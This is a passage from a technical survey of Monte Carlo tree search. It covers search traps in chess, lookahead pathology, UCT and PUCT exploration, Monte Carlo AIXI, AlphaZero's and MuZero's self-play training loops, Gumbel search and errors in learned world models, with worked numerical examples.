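The chain was designed to defeat UCT, but a related difficulty arises in ordinary chess games. Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010), in *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning*, define a trap as a position, reached by a player's bad move, from which the opponent can force a win in a few moves. A full-width minimax search, which examines every move to a fixed depth, finds a level-k trap by searching to depth k + 1.

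Such traps are common in chess. In a sample of 200 grandmaster games, about 12% of positions after 47 half-moves contained a shallow trap. Traps are rare in Go, where the result depends on territory across the whole board and a game is unlikely to end abruptly.

Ramanujan and colleagues gave UCT as many nodes as minimax needed to find each trap. The table shows UCT's estimates for four positions on a scale from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win). The correct value of every trap move is −1.

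| Level of the trap | UCT's preferred move | Trap move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.083 | −0.250 |
| 3 | +0.020 | −0.012 |
| 5 | −0.056 | −0.066 |
| 7 | +0.011 | +0.004 |

UCT ranks the trap below its preferred move each time, but only by a very small margin at levels 5 and 7. To see whether more visits would help, the researchers started the search inside the trap and allowed ten visits for every node minimax needed. The estimate soon fell to −1 for the level-3 trap. For traps at level 5 and above, it generally stayed above −0.15, although some runs found the level-7 trap.

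In the level-7 trap, nearly 95% of simulations searched too deep, exploring nodes beyond the depth at which the game was already lost. Most of the opponent's replies in a trap are harmless, so random rollouts usually miss the winning one and return a normal-looking result. The selection rule then sends the search further down lines that a competent opponent would never allow. A full-width search avoids this problem because it checks every reply before it goes deeper.

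Full-width search is not always better, however. Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2012), in *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods*, played UCT against minimax in chess, giving neither side any chess knowledge beyond the rules. Minimax scored each non-terminal leaf with one random rollout. With draws counted as half a win, UCT scored 74% against depth-2 minimax and 96% against depth-6 minimax while searching about the same number of nodes.

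The evaluation function of GNU Chess made UCT much stronger, and 100 simulations with it scored 85.5% against 10,000 simulations with random rollouts. But when minimax used the same function, UCT with 50,000 simulations was only about as strong as minimax of depth 2, so a poor evaluation function cannot fully explain UCT's weakness in chess. Of 50 grandmaster games, 52% contained at least one milder trap, in which a wrong move costs a significant advantage rather than the game.

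### When more search makes the choice worse

A larger search does not always choose better moves than a smaller one. In the 1980s researchers found artificial games in which deeper minimax search led to worse moves, a phenomenon called lookahead pathology. The effect was strongest in games with many moves per position, little similarity between neighbouring positions, and an evaluation function with few distinct values.

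Nguyen and Ramanujan looked for the same effect in UCT. In their artificial games, every position is a win for one of the players, and a player with a winning position always has at least one move that keeps the win. Each other move loses the win with a fixed probability, called the critical rate. At a rate of 0 every move keeps the win, and at a rate of 1 only one move does. They estimated that the rate was above 0.9 in about 40–50% of sampled chess positions, using deep searches by the chess program Stockfish to approximate the positions' true values.

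They prove that at a critical rate of 1, UCT shows lookahead pathology if *c* is large enough, even when it evaluates every position perfectly. The case of two moves per position shows why. A position is certainly won directly after a winning move and certainly lost directly after a losing one. Further down, both branches contain won and lost positions, and the difference between their shares of wins halves at each level, falling to about a thousandth ten levels down. A planner that looked one move ahead and used its perfect evaluations would choose correctly, but one that searches deeper and averages all its evaluations gives most weight to positions where the difference has almost disappeared.

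The theorem requires *c* to be at least √(N³ / (2 log N)) for a search of *N* nodes, which is about 8,500 for 1,000 nodes. No one would choose such a large value, because the search would spread evenly regardless of its results. Nguyen and Ramanujan also report experimental evidence of pathology in a range of these games. More search can therefore make a decision worse even with a perfect model, but the proof does not show that this happens at ordinary values of *c*.

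### Averaging and maximising

Exact planning takes the maximum over actions, while UCT's backup takes an average over everything it has tried. The two agree in the limit because UCT tries poor actions less and less often. Until then, old mistakes hold the average down. In the paper on sampling-style search, Ramanujan and colleagues calculate how long recovery takes. If a node has an average of *v* after *n* visits, and every later visit returns 1, it needs

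n (τ − v) / (1 − τ)

more visits to bring the average up to τ. If 100 simulations have left Route B with an average of 0.25, the planner needs 88 successful passes in a row to lift it above Route A's 0.6.

One test of this effect used a tree of 20 levels in which the first player had to take the left-hand branch to win, but random samples made the losing right-hand branch look better. When the winning plan lay near the root and the opponent's refutation of the right-hand branch lay deep, UCT needed about 560 simulations if its first few samples favoured the left-hand branch and about 3,800 if they favoured the right-hand one.

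A maximising backup would recover faster. It gives each node the value of its best action, so Route B's value would jump to 1 as soon as a simulation found left-then-right. But the maximum is unreliable when the estimates are noisy. Suppose a node has five actions that each win half the time, and each has had one rollout. The mean of the five results is correct on average, but in 31 cases out of 32 their maximum is 1.

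Whether averaging or maximising backups work better depends on the quality of the leaf values. Ramanujan and Selman cite Coulom's finding that, with random rollouts, averaging is better at nodes with few visits and maximising is better at nodes with many, and they found the same in Mancala. With an evaluation function, a single visit can give a good estimate. Their strongest Mancala player combined UCT's selective search with an evaluation function and maximising backups, and it beat both ordinary UCT and minimax with alpha-beta pruning.

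Neither kind of backup helps with the hazard if none of the samples includes the loss.

### Monte Carlo AIXI

The clearest case of MCTS standing in for expectimax is the approximation of AIXI by Veness and colleagues. This idealised agent does not know what environment it is in. At time *t* it chooses

aₜ = arg max Σ max Σ … max Σ (rₜ + … + rₜ₊ₘ) · Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)).

The maxima run over the agent's actions, and the sums between them run over the observations and rewards it might receive, up to *m* steps ahead. The last sum is the world model, which covers every computer program *q* that would produce those observations and rewards in response to those actions. It gives a program of ℓ(q) bits the weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), so shorter programs count for more. No computer can evaluate this formula exactly. Even with a simpler world model, an agent with four actions, 16 possible combinations of observation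 and reward, and a horizon of ten steps has 64¹⁰, or about 10¹⁸, possible trajectories.

Veness and colleagues replaced the maxima and sums with a version of UCT. Since the agent cannot see the full state, each node stands for a history of actions, observations and rewards. After each action, the planner draws one observation and reward from the model. New leaves get their value from a rollout to the horizon. A thousand simulations with a horizon of ten need at most 10,000 draws from the model, but the tree omits any outcome that was never drawn.

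The planner also updates the model along each simulated trajectory to reflect what the agent would have learned by that point. It can therefore choose an action for the information it provides, as an expectimax planner would.

The world model replaces the set of all programs with a set of prediction suffix trees. Each tree predicts the next bit of the agent's experience from up to *D* preceding bits. Context tree weighting combines the predictions of all trees up to depth *D* in time proportional to *D*, while a direct calculation would take time of order 2 to the power 2ᴰ. Simpler trees again receive more weight.

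Each replacement has its own guarantee. For the model, if the true environment is in its set with an initial weight of 1/1,000, the expected squared errors of its predictions add up to at most ln 1,000, about 6.9, over the agent's life. This bound covers only predictions about actions the agent takes, but a planner also relies on predictions about actions it rejects. An environment that depends on events more than *D* bits back may not be in the set, and the model can then remain wrong however much data it receives.

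The convergence theorem also applies to the search, because one can treat each history as a state. But the theorem doesn't bound the search error after the number of simulations the agent can run between two real actions.

Veness and colleagues call their agent the first computationally feasible approximation to AIXI and report encouraging results on various problems with chance events and incomplete observations. They select rollout actions uniformly at random unless they state otherwise, and list learning a better rollout policy as future work.

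## Learned policies and values, and the training loop around the search

MCTS can use prior knowledge in its rollout policy or in the starting values of new nodes, but either can make the search worse. Nguyen, Lee and Leong (2012), in *Bootstrapping Monte Carlo Tree Search with an Imperfect Heuristic*, tested both on a simulated boat that must cross a map with shifting winds and random obstacles. Their rule of thumb, to steer as directly as possible towards the goal, is close to optimal in open water but can leave the boat going back and forth behind an obstacle. UCT did worse with this rule than without it, whether the rule supplied the starting values or the rollouts. Nguyen and colleagues instead gave every node the extra option of following the rule from there to the end. The search could use this option where it worked well and neglect it elsewhere, so UCT still converged to the right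 answer.

AlphaGo and its successors give learned guidance much more control over the search.

### Policy and value networks

AlphaGo, a Go program from DeepMind, was the first program to beat a world champion at the game. It added two networks to MCTS. The policy network gives every move in a position a probability, called the prior, and the search narrows the tree by concentrating on moves with high priors. The value network estimates the result of the game from a given position. The search uses this estimate to score its leaves, so the tree can be shallower because the search no longer has to reach the end of the game.

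AlphaGo still used rollouts, scoring each leaf with a weighted average of the value network's estimate and the result of a rollout (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017, *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*). Its policy network first learned to predict human moves from 30 million positions and then improved by reinforcement learning. AlphaGo Zero dropped both the rollouts and the human games. DeepMind (2017) reported that it started from random play, learned only from games against itself, and won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion.

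In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) applied nearly the same method to chess, shogi and Go under the name AlphaZero. A single network takes the position and returns the priors and a value between −1 (loss) and 1 (win).

Like UCT, AlphaZero averages the values of the leaves below each move. Silver and colleagues suggest that this suits a neural network, which sometimes makes large errors, because averaging over many leaves tends to cancel these errors, while minimax passes the largest ones up to the root. They did not test this explanation separately. The cancellation depends on the errors being largely unrelated. If the network misjudges a whole type of position, it may misjudge most of the leaves below a move in the same direction, and averaging will not help.

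### How the prior directs the search

AlphaZero selects moves with a rule called PUCT, in which the P stands for "predictor". In the form given by Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, the search takes the action with the highest value of

Q̄(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)).

Q̄(s, a) is the average leaf value of the simulations that took *a* in state *s*. An untried action has no average, so the program has to assign it a value. *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) says that AlphaZero assigns 0 on a scale from 0 to 1, the same value as a certain loss.

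The rest of the formula is an exploration bonus. The constant *c* sets its size, and P(s, a) is the prior, so an action with twice the prior gets twice the bonus. N(s) is the number of simulations that have passed through *s*, and its square root makes an action's bonus grow slowly while the search takes other actions. N(s, a) is the number of simulations that took *a*, so the bonus falls each time the search takes that action.

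UCT tries every action once before it compares them. PUCT tries a new action only when its bonus exceeds the score of the best action tried so far. This makes it practical to search Go, which has 362 possible actions, with a few hundred simulations, but it also means the search may never try a good move.

In the basic two-route problem, let the policy network give Route A a prior of 0.99 and Route B a prior of 0.01, with c = 1.25. The value network correctly scores Route A at 0.6, and the assumed value of an untried action is 0. After *N* simulations, all of them through Route A, the two scores are

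A: 0.6 + 1.25 × 0.99 × √N / (1 + N)

B: 0 + 1.25 × 0.01 × √N.

AlphaZero used 800 simulations per move during training. At N = 800, Route A scores 0.64 and Route B scores 0.35, so the search ends without trying Route B. B's score does not overtake A's until about the 2,500th simulation. Even a perfect value network would make no difference, because the search never uses it to evaluate Route B.

The wait before the search tries Route B is very sensitive to that route's prior. Halving the prior to 0.005 raises the wait to about 9,600 simulations, and a search of 800 simulations would try Route B only if the prior were at least 0.018. If untried actions were assumed to have a value of 0.5 instead of 0, the search would try Route B after about 220 simulations.

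A single visit to Route B may also not be enough. If the value network scores the start of Route B at 0.25, the value of random play from there, the search returns to Route A and does not try B again until about the 3,500th simulation. It can find that going left and then right returns 1 only after further visits.

### Noise at the root

During training, AlphaZero adds random noise to the priors at the root. The noise is a set of probabilities drawn from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter α. Silver and colleagues set α to 0.3 for chess, 0.15 for shogi and 0.03 for Go, in inverse proportion to the typical number of legal moves. A small α puts most of the noise on a few moves at a time, so different searches test different unlikely moves.

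Suppose the noise makes up a quarter of the prior and happens to give Route B a probability of 0.2. B's prior is then 0.75 × 0.01 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.0575, and the search first tries B after about 100 simulations instead of 2,500. With 700 simulations left, the search has a good chance of finding the reward.

The noise applies only at the root. If the policy network gives a very low prior to going right after going left on Route B, noise at the first decision doesn't help the search find that move. Noise can help there only if the program actually takes Route B and goes left in a training game, because the later decision then becomes the root of a new search. Outside training there is usually no noise, so the search keeps missing any move that the network still undervalues.

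Danihelka and colleagues point out that if the policy network is already optimal, adding noise to it can only make it worse. As a different safeguard, Anthony and colleagues kept UCT's exploration term in their program and added the policy network's probability as a bonus, so the search tries every move at the root at least once.

### The training loop

AlphaZero begins with a randomly initialised network and repeats these steps:

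1. Play a game against itself. Before each move, run a search guided by the current network, and then pick a move with probability proportional to the visit counts at the root.
2. Store each position with its visit counts, converted into a probability π̂(a) for each move, and with the final result *z* of the game, which is 1, 0 or −1.
3. Adjust the network so that its move probabilities *p* come closer to π̂ and its value *v* comes closer to *z*.
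4. Use the adjusted network in later searches.

Step 3 minimises the loss

(z − v)² − Σ π̂(a) ln p(a) + k‖θ‖².

The first term penalises errors in the predicted result. The second is smallest when *p* equals π̂, so it trains the policy network to reproduce the search, which is the distillation step. The last term keeps the network's weights θ from growing too large, and the constant *k* sets its strength.

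The search uses most of the computation in training. To train AlphaZero on each board game, Silver and colleagues used 5,000 of Google's first-generation TPU chips to generate self-play games and 64 second-generation chips to fit the network. The chess network learned from 44 million games in nine hours. In AlphaGo Zero, a new network generated games only if it scored at least 55% against the previous best, but AlphaZero always used the latest version.

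The same loop can make a blind spot worse. In the two-route problem without noise, all 800 simulations go through Route A, so the search's output is π̂ = (1, 0). Training on this output moves Route B's prior from 0.01 towards 0, and the next search would need more simulations to try Route B. The program never plays Route B in its games, so it never learns how to continue from there.

The value network learns from the results of the program's own games, including its mistakes and deliberate exploration. Its estimate *v* therefore approximates the result of the program's usual play from a position, which may differ from the minimax value. If the program regularly mishandles a winning endgame, the network will learn to score that endgame as less than a win.

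However, learning from results can help with rare events that a single search would miss. In the hazard variant, a program that takes the good continuation in a thousand training games will incur the loss about ten times. A value network scaled for such large returns would learn a value near −9, the average result, because predicting the average minimizes squared error. This works only if the network can distinguish the dangerous state from similar safe ones and the program keeps visiting that state often enough.

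### Expert iteration

Anthony and colleagues developed the same loop independently of AlphaGo Zero and called it expert iteration. They started from imitation learning, in which an apprentice learns to copy an expert. Normally the apprentice can't become much better than the expert. In expert iteration, the expert is a tree search and the apprentice is a neural network that also guides the search, so as the network improves, the search it learns from improves too.

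Anthony and colleagues tested their method on Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides with a chain of stones. On a 9 × 9 board, the networks kept improving from one round to the next and learned faster than networks trained by REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning method without search. They think the search helps because it considers several replies to each move, so the policy does not adapt too closely to one opponent. Later apprentices, playing without search, beat the experts from earlier in training.

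*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* compared two training targets: the move that the search finally chose, and the share of simulations given to each move. It adopted the second, as AlphaZero later did. If a search of 10,000 simulations divides them 5,100 to 4,900 between two moves, the first target treats the less-visited move as wrong, while the second shows that the search found the moves about equally good. After training on 100,000 positions, networks trained on the two targets were almost equally accurate at predicting the search's move. But the network trained on simulation shares was stronger by 50 ± 13 points on the Elo rating scale, which means winning about 57% of games against the other network.

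Another reason to keep the shares is that the network will guide later searches, so it needs sensible probabilities even for moves the current search rejects.

### When the search improves the policy

The loop makes progress only if the search chooses better than the network would have chosen alone. Danihelka and colleagues state the condition for a single decision. Let q(a) be the expected return from taking *a* and then following the current policy. If *A* is the action chosen after the search, the search improves the policy, or at least doesn't make it worse, when

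E[q(A)] ≥ Σ P(a) q(a).

The right-hand side is the expected value of an action sampled from the policy network. If the condition holds in every state, a standard result in reinforcement learning implies that the new policy is at least as good as the old one everywhere.

A search can easily break this condition. Danihelka and colleagues give an example in which choosing the best of the most probable actions is worse than not searching. Three actions have values 0, 0 and 1, and the network gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Without search, sampling an action from these probabilities yields an average value of 0.2. If the search has only two simulations and uses them on the two most probable actions, it never tries the third and yields 0.

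The two-route problem gives a milder version. If the network already plays Route B correctly after the first move, its policy is worth 0.99 × 0.6 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.604. The search of 800 simulations always chooses Route A, which is worth 0.6. The loss is small, but training then makes the network less likely to choose the better route, and the next round starts from that weakened network.

Even when the condition holds for the search, the loop can fail to improve the policy for other reasons. The action values may be wrong, because the search estimates them from the value network and a limited number of simulations. The network may also be unable to reproduce the search's choices, or may improve in some positions and get worse in others that it sees less often. AlphaGo Zero's 55% test guarded against a general loss of strength, but a network could pass it and still play some positions worse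 than before.

### Visit counts as an approximate optimisation

AlphaZero's designers chose the PUCT formula by hand, without deriving it from a stated objective. Grill and colleagues found the objective that it approximately optimises. Let *y* be a set of probabilities over the *k* actions in a state. The shares of visits in an AlphaZero search tend towards the *y* that maximises

Σ y(a) Q̄(a) − λ · KL(P, y), where λ = c√N / (k + N).

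The first part rewards *y* for putting probability on actions with high estimated values. KL(P, y) = Σ P(a) ln(P(a) / y(a)) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when *y* equals the prior and grows as they move apart. It penalises *y* for leaving the prior, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Researchers call this regularised policy optimisation. Since λ shrinks roughly as 1/√N, a longer search relies more on its own value estimates and less on the network's prior.

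The exact solution is

y(a) = λP(a) / (α − Q̄(a)),

with α chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1. In the two-route problem with N = 800, λ is about 0.044. If the search has correctly valued Route B at 1, the solution gives B a probability of 0.89, even though its prior was 0.01. If Route B is still untried and keeps its assumed value of 0, the solution gives it 0.0007. So the exact solution reacts strongly to good values but can't correct a value that the search never estimated.

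With few simulations, visit counts only roughly approximate this solution. After five simulations, every action's share of the visits is a multiple of one fifth. An action discovered late has few visits however good it looks, and an action with no visits gets a target of zero. Grill and colleagues prove that if the exact solution stays fixed during the search, no action's share differs from its share in that solution by more than (k − 1)/(k + N), where k is the number of actions, N is the number of simulations, and shares are computed after adding one visit to each action. For 18 actions, this bound is 0.74 after five simulations and 0.25 after fifty.

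They then replaced the counts with the exact solution in a smaller version of MuZero, AlphaZero's successor with a learned world model. They tested it on the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, which has at most 18 actions. With five simulations per move, the exact solution learned faster and reached much higher scores. The gap was small from about 24 simulations, and at 50 the exact solution was only slightly better.

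Grill and colleagues also tested each use of the exact solution separately. At five simulations, most of the gain came from using it as the training target. At 50 simulations, using it as the target no longer made a noticeable difference, and the remaining gain came from using it to select actions inside the tree, where deeper nodes still have few visits.

### Labels from an exact planner

Grill and colleagues' exact solution still uses the search's own values, so their experiment measures only the harm from rough visit counts, not from all search error. An exact planner would also supply the right values. In the basic two-route problem, it would label Route B as correct whatever the network's prior. Training on this label would raise B's probability in the same situation where training on AlphaZero's visit counts lowers it.

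Distillation has a different effect in the hazard variant, where it can make the policy more dangerous than the searches it learned from. Suppose each search passes through the good continuation fifty times and the training label is the move the search chooses. In 61% of searches, no simulation includes the loss and the label is Route B. In the other 39%, at least one simulation includes it and the label is Route A. The second term of the AlphaZero loss function is smallest when the network reproduces the average of its labels, so the network learns to give Route B a probability of 0.61. If it then plays its most probable move, it takes Route B every time. An exact planner would have labelled every example Route A.

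More training data does not remove this error, because all the labels come from the same kind of search. Longer searches would help. At about 69 passes, the chance of missing the loss falls below one half, and the network's most probable move changes to Route A. A value network that has learned about the loss from played games would also help.

### Gumbel search

Danihelka and colleagues designed a search that satisfies the improvement condition with any number of simulations, provided that it correctly evaluates the actions it tries. It samples actions with the Gumbel-Max trick. For each action, the program draws a random number *g(a)* from the Gumbel distribution, for example as −ln(−ln *u*) for a uniform random *u* between 0 and 1, and adds it to the logarithm of the action's prior. The action with the highest total is a random sample from the policy, and the *n* actions with the highest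 totals are *n* samples drawn without replacement.

The simplest version of the search has three steps:

1. Draw the random numbers and select the *n* actions with the highest g(a) + ln P(a).
2. Evaluate each of these actions to obtain q(a).
3. Among them, choose the action with the highest g(a) + ln P(a) + σ(q(a)), where σ is any increasing function.

The proof is short. Let *a* be the action with the highest total before the search and *b* the action chosen after it. The program chose *b* because

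g(b) + ln P(b) + σ(q(b)) ≥ g(a) + ln P(a) + σ(q(a)).

But *a* had the highest total without the values, so g(a) + ln P(a) ≥ g(b) + ln P(b). Both inequalities can hold only if σ(q(b)) ≥ σ(q(a)), which means q(b) ≥ q(a). So for every draw of the random numbers, the search chooses an action at least as good as *a*. Since *a* is the action the policy network would have sampled on its own, the search does at least as well as the network on average. The argument holds only if the program uses the same random numbers in steps 1 and 3.

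In the example with three actions and two simulations, the good action has a 49% chance of being sampled. If σ gives enough weight to the values, the program chooses the good action whenever it is sampled, so the search earns about 0.49 on average. The network alone earns 0.2, and the search that tried the two most probable actions earns 0.

When one simulation gives only a rough estimate of an action's value, the program uses Sequential Halving. It divides its simulations equally among the sampled actions, drops the worse half, and repeats until one action is left. *Deep reinforcement learning uncovers processes for separating azeotropic mixtures without prior knowledge* (2023), which applies the method to the design of chemical plants, gives a worked case. With 200 simulations and 16 sampled actions, there are four rounds:

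| Round | Actions left | Simulations per action | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 3 | 48 |
| 2 | 8 | 6 | 48 |
| 3 | 4 | 12 | 48 |
| 4 | 2 | 28 | 56 |

UCT and PUCT are designed to do well on average over all their simulations. This is unnecessary at the root, where only the final choice matters and simulating a bad move does no harm beyond the time it takes. Sequential Halving therefore uses its simulations to tell the best candidates apart.

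Danihelka and colleagues also change the training target. They give untried actions an estimate of the policy's overall value instead of 0, and raise or lower each action's prior according to how its value compares with this estimate. In the two-route problem, if the search has tried only Route A, the estimate is about 0.6. Neither route then looks better than average, so Route B's prior stays at about 0.01 instead of falling towards 0. Danihelka and colleagues prove that this target also satisfies the improvement condition if the values are correct.

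In practice the search would try both routes, because it samples up to 16 actions and there are only two. In the board-game settings, values have enough weight to overcome B's low prior, so if the value network scored Route B at 1, the program would choose it after two simulations. If the network scored it at 0.25, the program would choose Route A. The guarantee covers the choice among evaluated actions but does not correct errors in their values.

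On a 9 × 9 Go board, MuZero failed to learn when it trained with 16 or fewer simulations per move, while Gumbel MuZero learned reliably with two. Danihelka and colleagues tested the strength of both with 800 simulations, so the difference came from training. On Ms. Pac-Man, MuZero failed to learn with four or fewer simulations, and Gumbel MuZero again learned with two. In full-sized Go and chess, with 400 simulations per move, the Gumbel versions matched or outperformed the originals. Gumbel MuZero's advantage is therefore mainly in searches with few simulations relative to the number of actions.

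When a robot has a continuous range of actions, no search can list them all. In *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces*, Hubert, Schrittwieser and colleagues extend the theory of policy improvement to searches that consider only a small random sample of actions. An unlikely action may be missing from one sample but can appear in another. If each sample consists of 16 draws, an action with a prior probability of 0.01 has about a 15% chance of being included, so a program that meets the same situation many times in training will almost certainly try it.

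Recent work treats the Gumbel search as an established alternative. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls its provable improvement unusual among versions of MCTS, many of which are mainly heuristics. *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026) uses Gumbel AlphaZero to compare the difficulty of different rules for a puzzle game, because ordinary AlphaZero does not guarantee improvement with few simulations. *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (2026) describes the search as a series of small policy improvements, each of which shifts the policy inside the tree towards actions with higher estimated values. Its experiments in chess and 9 × 9 Go compare agents that search this way with AlphaZero's PUCT search at several simulation budgets, with and without a network that estimates the value of each action directly.

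### Acting without the search

A trained policy network can choose a move in a single evaluation. How well it plays compared with the search it learned from depends on the problem and the training data. Anthony and colleagues mention an earlier attempt to distill MCTS for Atari games, in which the network played far worse than the search even after learning from 800,000 moves. By contrast, their own Hex network, trained on 400,000 positions, won 87 of 162 games against the search it had learned from, which used 10,000 simulations with random rollouts for each move.

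A network can play as well as the search without choosing the same moves. The first version of that network, trained on 100,000 positions, agreed with the search on only about half of its moves. Many of the disagreements must have been harmless, since several moves in Hex can be about equally good.

A network can also do better than any single search it copied, because training on many similar positions averages out some of the random errors in each search. It cannot average out errors that most of the searches share, as in the hazard variant.

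Without search, the program cannot check a move in the current position. A network may select a move that is usually good but is refuted here by one reply, which even a short search might find. When Anthony and colleagues put the same Hex network back into an MCTS program, it won 97% of games against MCTS without the network. Doubling the simulations of plain MCTS raised its score to only 56%. On its own, the network had roughly equalled plain MCTS, so most of the gain came from using the two together.

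A network that plays without search cannot spend more computation on a difficult decision, and it may reach positions that never appeared in training. AlphaZero learns from games in which a search picked every move, so its network playing alone can make an early mistake and reach a position that the search would have avoided. Anthony and colleagues reduced this problem by having the network itself play the games that supplied new training positions, then running a search on each position to obtain the correct label.

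In some settings, search at decision time adds little to average scores. In *Muesli*, Hessel, Danihelka and colleagues (2021) trained an agent that learns a model alongside its policy but acts directly from the policy network, without a deep search. It matched MuZero's scores on Atari and ran nearly as fast as agents with no model. However, rare losses barely affect average scores, so a policy that fails once in a thousand games can have nearly the same average as one that never fails.

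## Searching with a learned model and a learned value function

AlphaZero searches with the true rules of its game, so only errors in its network can mislead the search. MuZero and most robot planners must also learn the world model, so both the predicted states and the values at the leaves contain errors. A planner that picks the highest-scoring candidate then tends to pick one whose errors inflate its score.

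### Why the best-looking option is usually overrated

Suppose an agent knows that Route A returns 0.6 and can also choose among ten unfamiliar routes that each actually return 0.5. Its estimates for these routes are correct on average, but each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.2. Each estimate has a 31% chance of exceeding 0.6, and the chance that at least one of the ten does is 97.5%, so the agent almost always passes over Route A. The highest of the ten estimates averages 0.81, but the agent still receives 0.5. With 100 such routes the highest estimate averages 1.00, and with 1,000 it averages 1.15.

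No single estimate is biased here. The bias comes from selection, and it follows from a general inequality:

E[ maxₐ Q̂(a) ] ≥ maxₐ E[ Q̂(a) ].

A fresh, independent estimate of the route the agent had picked would average 0.5 again. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) calls the problem overestimation bias and attributes it to using the same network to select an action and to evaluate it. An error common to all the options would be harmless because it would not change their order.

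Training can make the bias larger. Many methods train the value of a state towards the next reward plus the highest estimated value one step later, so any excess passes back to earlier states. If each step adds an excess of 0.01 and the discount factor γ is 0.99, the total can approach 1. An agent can correct an inflated estimate of an action's value only if it takes that action and observes the return.

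### Errors in predicted states and errors in leaf values

A world model feeds each predicted state back in to predict the next one, so a small early error affects every later prediction. Suppose each prediction adds an error of 0.01 and multiplies the existing error by 1.5. The predicted state is off by about 0.05 after three steps and by 1.1 after ten. All the leaves below a wrong state inherit its error, so averaging over them does not remove it.

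The value function adds error once, at the leaf, and discounting over a horizon of h steps multiplies that error by γʰ. With γ = 0.99, 97% of the error reaches the planner's score when h is 3, and 61% when h is 50. A longer horizon therefore reduces the effect of bad leaf values but gives the model's errors more time to compound.

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TD-M(PC)²*, put the sources of error into one bound. They consider an agent that repeatedly plans *h* steps ahead and retrains its value function. In the long run, its expected return falls short of the best possible by at most

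2/(1 − γʰ) · [ C + ε_p/2 + γʰ(1 + γ²)/(1 − γ)² · ε_v ],

where C = ε_m · [ R_max Σ tγᵗ + γʰ h V_max ]

and the sum runs from t = 0 to h − 1. Here ε_m is the largest error in the model's next-state probabilities, ε_p is the planner's own suboptimality and ε_v is the largest error in the value function. With γ = 0.99 and a horizon of three, the factor on ε_v inside the brackets is about 19,000, so the bound is far too loose to predict an actual loss. It does show that improving the model leaves the other two terms where they were.

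### What MuZero's model predicts

A learned model doesn't have to predict everything the agent will see. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, built MuZero from three learned functions:

1. The representation function turns past observations, such as recent Atari screens, into a hidden state, which is an array of numbers.
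2. The dynamics function takes a hidden state and an action and returns the next hidden state and a predicted reward.
3. The prediction function takes a hidden state and returns a probability for each action and a value.

MuZero applies the representation function once, at the root, and then builds the tree with the dynamics and prediction functions. The search is similar to AlphaZero's.

For training, the program takes a stretch of recorded play and applies the dynamics function to the actions that the agent really took, for five steps. It then adjusts all three functions together to reduce

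Σ (reward error + value error + policy error) + c‖θ‖²,

where the sum runs over the starting state and the five steps after it. The target for the reward is the observed reward. The policy target is the same as AlphaZero's, and so is the value target in board games. In Atari the value target is the next few rewards plus the search's own estimate of what follows them.

This loss does not require the hidden state to match the real state or to contain enough information to redraw the screen, so the model can leave out details that never affect the score. Researchers call a model value equivalent if it predicts the same returns as the real environment for every policy in some set, regardless of its internal states.

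MuZero matched AlphaZero in Go, chess and shogi without being given the rules, and outscored the previous best Atari agent in 42 of 57 games. In Go, its learned model still worked well in ten-second searches, although its training searches took about a tenth of a second.

Because the dynamics function is deterministic, the model can predict only one outcome for the good continuation in the hazard variant of the two-route problem, although there are really two. If the training data contain the loss often enough, the prediction approaches the average return of −9, and the planner avoids the continuation. But no trajectory in the tree has a loss of 1,000, so a separate check for such a trajectory would not find one.

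### Plans far from the training data

MuZero's training compares the model's predictions with real outcomes only for the actions the agent took. If the agent always took Route A, the model's predictions for Route B would be guesses based on other situations.

In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues measured how much this matters. They trained 30 agents each on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a cart) and a deterministic version of Lunar Lander, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They gave the model a sequence of actions and compared the total reward it predicted with the total in the real game.

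For the agent's own behaviour, the predictions were nearly perfect over short horizons but became steadily worse over longer ones, even within the number of steps covered in training (ten for the first two games and five for Breakout). He and colleagues then tested every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four actions in the other games. The model's error tended to be larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose.

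They also used models from one stage of training to evaluate the same agent's policy from another stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training evaluated later policies very inaccurately. A model that doesn't predict higher rewards for a better policy can't help a planner find that policy, however long the planner searches. The effect was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because five steps are too few for the policies' rewards to differ much.

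To see how these errors affect planning, He and colleagues replaced MuZero's leaf values with random rollouts, so that the results depended on the model rather than the value network. They searched with the learned prior and then with a uniform prior, which lets the search explore freely. Free search with the learned model failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. In Cart Pole it worked somewhat, but much less well than free search with the true rules.

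Planning in the learned model with the learned prior improved on the policy network in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but not in Breakout. When the search used the true rules, the learned prior's advantage over the uniform one shrank quickly with more simulations, as expected if the prior only saves time. The advantage persisted when the search used the learned model. In Cart Pole, He and colleagues confirmed that the prior led the search to trajectories on which the model was more accurate.

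An exact planner would ignore the prior and consider every action sequence, including those the model predicts worst. With MuZero's model, it would have no search error but could act worse than MuZero's narrower search. The experiments cover only three small problems and the original training loss, so other learned models may work better with search that ignores the prior. Training the model to predict observations as well may help, though *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) found that this made MuZero's model slightly more accurate but did not qualitatively change the agent's behaviour.

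### Exhaustive search with exact states

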